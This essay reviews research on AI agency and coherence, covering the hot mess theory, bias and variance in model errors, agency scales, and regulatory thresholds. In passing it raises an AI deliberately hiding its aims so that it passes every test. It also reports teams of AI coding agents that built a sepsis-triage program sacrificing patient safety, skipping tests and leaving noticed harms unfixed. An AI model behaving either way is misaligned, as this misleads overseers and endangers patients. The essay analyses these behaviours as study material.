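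The models could have done better, since prompts urging them to make an effort produced work that beat the work from an ordinary prompt 76.8% of the time. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse than offering nothing. The experiment doesn't prove that the models lack preferences, because a conscientious professional might also write equally well for any decent client. But it shows that a ranking from forced choices can fail to predict what a model does elsewhere, and predicting behaviour is the main reason to attribute a goal.

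### Are smarter systems less coherent?

Mazeika and colleagues found more consistency in more capable models, but Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had earlier proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. For example, people are the cleverest animals, yet they often change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He tested the theory with a small survey.

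Four volunteers listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. All of them had or were working toward a PhD, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. None of them knew the hypothesis. The coherence group judged how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as pursuing one fixed utility function, how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoided undermining itself.

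The raters judged the more intelligent entries to be less coherent, whether they were living creatures, institutions or machine learning models. They also judged the machine learning models to be much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* later pointed out that the coherence question combines several ideas, which may explain the disagreement.

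Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that the raters might simply understand clever animals less well. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but do many more things whose purpose we can't see. He also noted that an entity could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. Suppose one system devotes 30% of its effort to its main goal and another devotes 80%. If the first has ten times the ability of the second, it puts nearly four times as much ability toward its goal.

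That possibility weakens his conclusion that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to pursue a harmful goal with superhuman persistence. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought the argument assumed that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, and considered this assumption obviously wrong. If the raters' trend is right, people are less coherent than insects, but they still destroy ants' nests when they build roads. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub suggested asking instead how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

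### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the raters' opinions with measurements. They had models attempt the same task many times and divided the errors into a systematic part, the bias, and a random part, the variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

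The table shows this calculation for three imaginary models on a question whose correct answer is A. It uses squared error, one of three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried, all of which gave similar results.

| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 40%, B 60% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
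| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The top two models are right equally often, but one has a favourite mistake while the other's mistakes are scattered.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more random on questions that made the models reason for longer. The difficulty of those questions doesn't fully explain this. Among attempts at the same question, errors were more random in the longer ones, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

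As Qwen3 models got larger, the random share of their error fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their systematic error shrank much faster than their random error. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

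The random part of the error is easier to remove than the bias, at least for questions with a fixed set of answers. Averaging $E$ independent attempts divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.2 and variance is 0.8, averaging eight attempts cuts the variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to about 0.33. An agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

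Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that their measure of incoherence can't support this conclusion. A model that hardly ever errs would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer, or a rock, would count as perfectly coherent. It also argues that Hägele and colleagues largely assume that AIs don't deliberately hide their aims. An AI that did so might answer every test question correctly, leaving no errors to analyse.

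The objection succeeds against the broad conclusion, because error-incoherence describes how a system fails at a task someone set. That term is better than the plain "incoherence" in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*. Hägele and colleagues concede that their tasks had well-specified targets. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve, because better training removes the other errors but not this one. The narrower finding, that long chains of reasoning make mistakes less predictable, is useful to anyone supervising an agent, although the models tested are now old.

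### Ant colonies, firms and teams of AI agents

The partners looking for an office had consistent preferences as individuals but not as a group, whereas some ant colonies are more consistent than their members. When rock ants need a new nest, scouts inspect possible sites and recruit nestmates more quickly to better ones. The colony moves once one site has enough visitors. In experiments that Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported in 2011, single ants changed their preference between two nests when a third, clearly worse one was available, but whole colonies did not. One likely reason is that most ants in a colony visit only one site, so the worse nest can rarely distort their comparisons.

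Firms have rules that play a similar role. Sohl-Dickstein speculated that these rules may let an organisation direct many people toward a more coherent goal than they could manage alone. In the discussion of the Hot Mess paper, however, one commenter thought Google was probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more capable.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied groups of copies of the same AI model. One agent managed the project and eight wrote code. In one task, they built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27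 patients, for an average cost of at least $1,445, so the agents had to compromise on one of the goals.

Teams sacrificed more safety than an agent working alone. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. On a task of recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

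Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, the single agent scored about 24 points higher on safety than the team, but only about four points higher after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news task less well. Another AI model labelled the behaviours and had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels.

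Neither reviewing one another's work nor a group chat reliably helped the agents. The most reliable fix combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. The agents all ran on the same model and knew about both goals, but the manager had given each coder only one part of the program to write, and no agent had the job of making the whole program safe.

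The teams were not necessarily less coherent. A program that misses more sepsis cases also costs less, so a team could have been consistently pursuing the cheaper compromise. The experiment shows that a group of identical agents can strike a different balance between goals than any of them would alone, so testing one agent is a poor way to find out what a team will do.

### Agents as coalitions

Ngo's 2020 list treats unity as a trait that agents have in different degrees. He has since proposed that an agent is a coalition of smaller agents with partly conflicting goals, which he calls coalitional agency. He wants one theory to cover people, companies, countries and the parts of a mind. He reasons that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn will develop ways to avoid or win such conflicts. The mice that regained goal-directed control when researchers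 quieted part of the striatum fit this idea fairly well, since a habit had apparently been overriding what they knew about the drink.

Ngo presented this as a rough sketch, and it still needs precise mathematics. *Hierarchical Agency* suggests one requirement, that a group must be the same type of object as its members. A theory in which agents vote on a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent.

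*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper that Ngo co-wrote, meets this requirement by treating every agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes. It combines the members' probabilities $P_i$, with weights $w_i$, by multiplying them:

$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i}$$

Suppose two friends are choosing dinner. One gives Thai food a probability of 0.60, pizza 0.39 and sushi 0.01, and the other swaps the figures for Thai and sushi. Averaging their probabilities gives pizza 39%. Multiplying them with equal weights gives pizza about 72%, because each friend nearly rules out the other's favourite. The paper proves that, by a measure based on the members' own probabilities, averaging can never leave every member of a group strictly better off, but multiplying sometimes can if there are at least three possible outcomes.

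This helps answer an objection to Ngo's proposal. A coalition that seeks compromises can violate the independence axiom and so fail to maximise expected utility. Critics suggest its members might restore consistency by picking a leader at random and following that leader's preferences. For the two friends, this would be the same as averaging, and they would often end up at a restaurant that one of them can't stand.

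Chawla and colleagues' formula selects one ranking at random to decide each of a language model's answers. This is closer to a random leader than to a coalition, although they describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts" and their results may look like evidence for coalitions. Researchers could test for the difference by offering a model three options, one of which is second in every ranking. The model should hardly ever pick that option if one ranking decides each answer, but should pick it often if a coalition decides.

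## Can a whole system be given an agency score?

Anyone who buys, insures or regulates an AI agent has to judge the whole product. Several researchers have made graded scales for this purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and settled on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. In brief, their levels are:

| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
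|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its user dictates | Can only observe | No goal | No tasks |
| 1 | Does one task alone | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Does several tasks, with a person ready to take over | Small effects through people, or substantial ones in a simulation | One goal that takes a complex series of steps | A family of related tasks |
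| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs a person for critical decisions | Small physical effects, substantial ones through people, or full control of a simulation | Splits a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Substantial physical effects, or full control through people | Balances and orders many difficult subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
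| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Full control of a physical environment | Also generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

The autonomy levels are adapted from the car industry's scale for self-driving. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change with how consequential its environment is, so it loses some information before anyone adds up the dimensions. For example, a program that completely controls a simulated city and a robot that can only nudge real objects both get a 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these levels a rough guide and suggest the weighting may need to change for particular uses.

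### Four systems and six comparisons

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems. The totals in the last column are not part of their scale.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

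Dung's dominance rule ranks one system above another only if it doesn't trail on any dimension. The rule ranks only three of the six pairs here: Claude above AlphaGo, Claude above ChatGPT, and Waymo above AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, each system leads on at least one dimension. For example, AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, while ChatGPT can do many more kinds of task.

The totals rank all four systems, but they hide these disagreements. Waymo's lead over Claude depends on counting every dimension equally. If generality counts twice, they tie at 16, and if it counts three times, Claude leads by 19 to 18. The other two results are less sensitive to the weights. AlphaGo would overtake ChatGPT only if autonomy counted more than four times as much as each other dimension, and ChatGPT would overtake Waymo only if generality counted more than five times as much.

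Adding scores also assumes that the steps between levels are all the same size. Nobody has shown that going from one family of tasks to several domains is as big a step as going from small physical effects to substantial ones. The dominance rule doesn't need this assumption, since it uses only the order of the levels.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose the ratings by judgement and didn't test whether other people would choose the same ones. Small differences could matter, because a rater who gave ChatGPT a 3 for autonomy would rank it above AlphaGo under the dominance rule. AlphaGo got a 1 for efficacy because it can't change the rules of Go, but someone who thought that winning at will amounted to controlling the game might give it a 3.

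### A personal agent from late 2026

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web unprompted, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). As an illustration only, the published definitions suggest these ratings for a Dot whose user approves important decisions:

- *Autonomy 3*, because it does most of the work but leaves critical decisions to the user.
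- *Efficacy 3*, because its emails and orders can have substantial effects, but mostly through other people.
- *Goal complexity 4*, because arranging a trip, for instance, means balancing price, dates and the user's other plans.
- *Generality 4*, because current models can handle most kinds of mental work.

The total is 14, the same as for the Waymo car, although the two have little in common. The Dot scores one point higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on generality. Agents can finish far longer tasks than they could in 2024, but the scale is too coarse to show much of that progress. Claude already had a 4 for goal complexity, and a 5 requires a system to generate its own goals without limit.

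The user's settings could change the total just as much, even if the model stayed the same. If the user connects only a calendar, efficacy might drop to 2 and the total to 13. If the user connects a bank account and lets the Dot spend freely, autonomy might rise to 4 and the total to 15. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that tools, memory and deployment can change a profile, and recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment.

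### Agenticness and its metrics

Bent uses the word "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency". To count as an agent, a system must make lasting changes to its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions. A system that meets these conditions is then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five traits: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (keeping and using memories over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

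Bent rates an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner at the threshold for environmental interaction and goals. It is intermediate on temporal coherence, because it stores maps, and on autonomy, because it can return to its charger when the battery is low. Learning is its weakest dimension, since it can't improve with experience. An AI assistant that manages a calendar, books travel and makes calls is intermediate on everything except learning, where it is at the threshold.

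Bent made these ratings alone and calls them "purely illustrative". They depend more on the product than on the model. Whether a language model with tools counts as an agent at all depends on how its developers have connected the tools.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collected existing metrics and benchmarks for each of the five dimensions. This could reduce the need for judgement, because two people applying the same formula to the same records should get the same answer. One example is a "Tool Dexterity Index", which gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −0.5 for ignoring a better one and −1 for misusing one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that chooses well seven times out of ten, ignores a better tool twice and misuses one once scores (7 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.5.

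However, many of these metrics measure competence. An agent that learns to pick better tools isn't necessarily pursuing its own goals any more than before, and some metrics only measure the cost of each finished task. Lassiter and Bent report that Feng and colleagues argue designers can set autonomy independently of capability, so evaluators should measure how much involvement an agent requires of its user. The survey's human intervention rate is closer to this, but the rate could also be low because nobody was monitoring the agent.

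### What does a system do when nobody asks?

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, scored six products from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions. These cover how far a product thinks unprompted, keeps its memory and identity over time, responds to its surroundings, takes the initiative with people, creates things on its own, understands itself and sets its own goals. Each product gets two scores per dimension, one for what it does during a user's task or conversation and one for what it does while idle.

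To get a 4 for idle behaviour, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test. The evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then checks whether the system still acts from its own internal state. An assistant that sends a news summary every morning gets only a 2, because a timer triggers the summary.

| System | Average while in use | Average while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |
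| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Manus and Hermes have identical scores on all seven dimensions while in use, but Hermes also does scheduled work overnight. Averaging the scores for when they are in use and when they are not would have hidden that difference. The scale rates products rather than models. Siri scores slightly higher than ChatGPT while in use because it is better connected to the phone and its apps, even though ChatGPT runs on a very capable model.

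The main weakness is that Presgraves did all the rating and also developed Airi, which ranked first. Presgraves rated Airi from about eleven months of use and the other five mostly from public documentation. Nobody knows whether independent raters would agree.

Airi's idle scores also depend on a disputed distinction. A timer wakes Airi, but Presgraves argues that the timer only supplies computing time, while Airi's internal state determines what it does next. A rater who rejected this argument would cap the affected scores at 2. If the cap applied to all six of Airi's idle scores of 4, its average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14. A developer could probably add a similar loop to many language-model agents without changing the model, so a high idle score may reflect a design choice more than the system's sophistication.

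Presgraves discloses these problems and admits the averages are less precise than they look. The separate scores are more useful, and the Idle-Gap Test is a good addition because it covers something task-length measures leave out.

### Turning agency down

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure and limit agency inside the model. They chose three dimensions that they consider separate from intelligence:

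- *Preference rigidity*: how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, whatever the task requires.
- *Independent operation*: how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- *Goal persistence*: how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails.

One proposal is to train probes to read each dimension of agency from the model's internal activity. A developer could then set an "agency slider", and software would shift the activity until a probe showed the chosen level. An agent that runs critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, so that it finishes its work reliably. Regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban systems above a ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores.

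Boddy and Joseph have not tested any of this. A probe would replace the human rater, but people would still have to choose its training scenarios, and probes trained on different scenarios might disagree. Reading the model's activity could also miss the consequences of its permissions. An agent could be just as persistent with access to a test account as with access to a company's payroll. Lowering persistence might also just make an agent worse at its job, which would cast doubt on whether persistence is separate from competence.

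### How well do raters agree?

None of these scales comes with a test of agreement between independent raters. The nearest evidence comes from related projects such as *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, for which Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 products. Seven of them shared the work, and at least one other person checked every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries, about 3%. But checking a colleague's answer is easier than producing the same one independently, and many entries were matters of record, such as prices and release dates.

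In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether ratings agree, using a scale for how well engineered an agent is. Language models rated 40 capabilities of 30 public agents, and fixed rules turned each agent's ratings into one of eight levels. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels were the same. When they judged different evidence about the same agents, only 11 of 22 matched.

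This is a concern for agency scales too, since most of Presgraves's ratings and all of Bent's depend on whatever documentation was available. Even the 27 matches may overstate the agreement, because 17 of the 18 agents that received a definite level received the same one. Agreement between language models also doesn't guarantee that people would agree with them.

### Do the traits rise together?

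A single score would lose little if systems that were high on one trait were nearly always high on the others. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models. Another language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step. The researchers used these labels and the agents' own words to calculate features such as how often one kind of action followed another. They adjusted for the task and the software around the model, then kept 79 features that were stable and differed between models.

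They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why some features vary together. They found two factors in the agents' actions, which they named "planful" and "deliberate", and four more in the agents' language. Newer models were more planful, and more planful models succeeded at more tasks. But newer models scored lower on two of the language factors, "responsible" and "energetic".

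This is evidence against a single score, but it isn't decisive. The features describe working style, and a model can write many plans without choosing its actions by their consequences. Zhao and colleagues analysed actions and language separately, so they could not have found one factor behind both. Their method also made the factors uncorrelated, so it can't show how far planfulness and deliberateness would otherwise rise together. Adjusting for the software also removed much of the effect of tools, which can greatly change a product's agency.

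Human ratings could make the traits look more closely related than they are. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) warns that very similar scores on different dimensions may reflect a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a product influences every score. Bent argues that the dimensions of agenticness do affect one another (a better memory, for example, helps a system learn) but gives no data on how strongly.

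### The regulator's threshold

Regulators still need to tell companies whether a rule applies to them, but they have little to build on. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) found only one formal government framework dedicated to agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026. According to that framework, there is "no consensus on what defines an agent".

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, offer regulators a single number. An evaluator scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then takes the average:

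$$\text{FIT} = \frac{P + F + V + T + C}{5}$$

A system that averages 3.0 is on the second-highest of five levels and may need stronger oversight. An average of 3.6 puts it on the highest level. Chiappetta and Mahari describe an imaginary contract-drafting system that scores about 3.0. If another rater took one point off one of its five scores, the average would be 2.8 and the system would drop a level. Chiappetta and Mahari call the cut-offs provisional and say it is still unresolved how reliably raters can score a system.

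The average also hides differences between systems. A system that scores 3 on every trait averages 3.0, and so does one that scores 4 for purpose, volition and temporal commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight. The second system starts things on its own and keeps going without anticipating what will happen. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest limiting long-running or self-started actions when foresight is low, and watching for manipulation when foresight and coherence are high. A regulator needs the separate scores to choose between these safeguards.

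A yes-or-no rule doesn't require a total. A driving examiner can fail someone for poor eyesight without averaging it with their parking. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Rule | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| Total of at least 13 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Waymo |
| At least 3 on every dimension | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| At least 4 for efficacy | Waymo |
| At least 3 for generality | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

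Staufer and colleagues used the second kind of rule to choose products for their index, requiring a minimum level of each of four traits: autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. That makes sense for a list of general-purpose agents. It would be a mistake as a safety rule, because it would exempt driverless cars for lacking generality.

Separate thresholds for each trait fit the risks better than a single score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link autonomy to the need for monitoring, efficacy to the amount of harm a system could do, goal complexity to the difficulty of checking its work, and generality to whether one industry's regulator can cover it. A rule can also apply to a dangerous combination of traits. For example, it could require continuous monitoring when autonomy and efficacy both reach 4, which would cover the Waymo car but not AlphaGo. However, separate thresholds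 give companies and regulators more ratings to argue about. Until someone tests whether independent raters agree, a system close to any cut-off could be rated above or below it.
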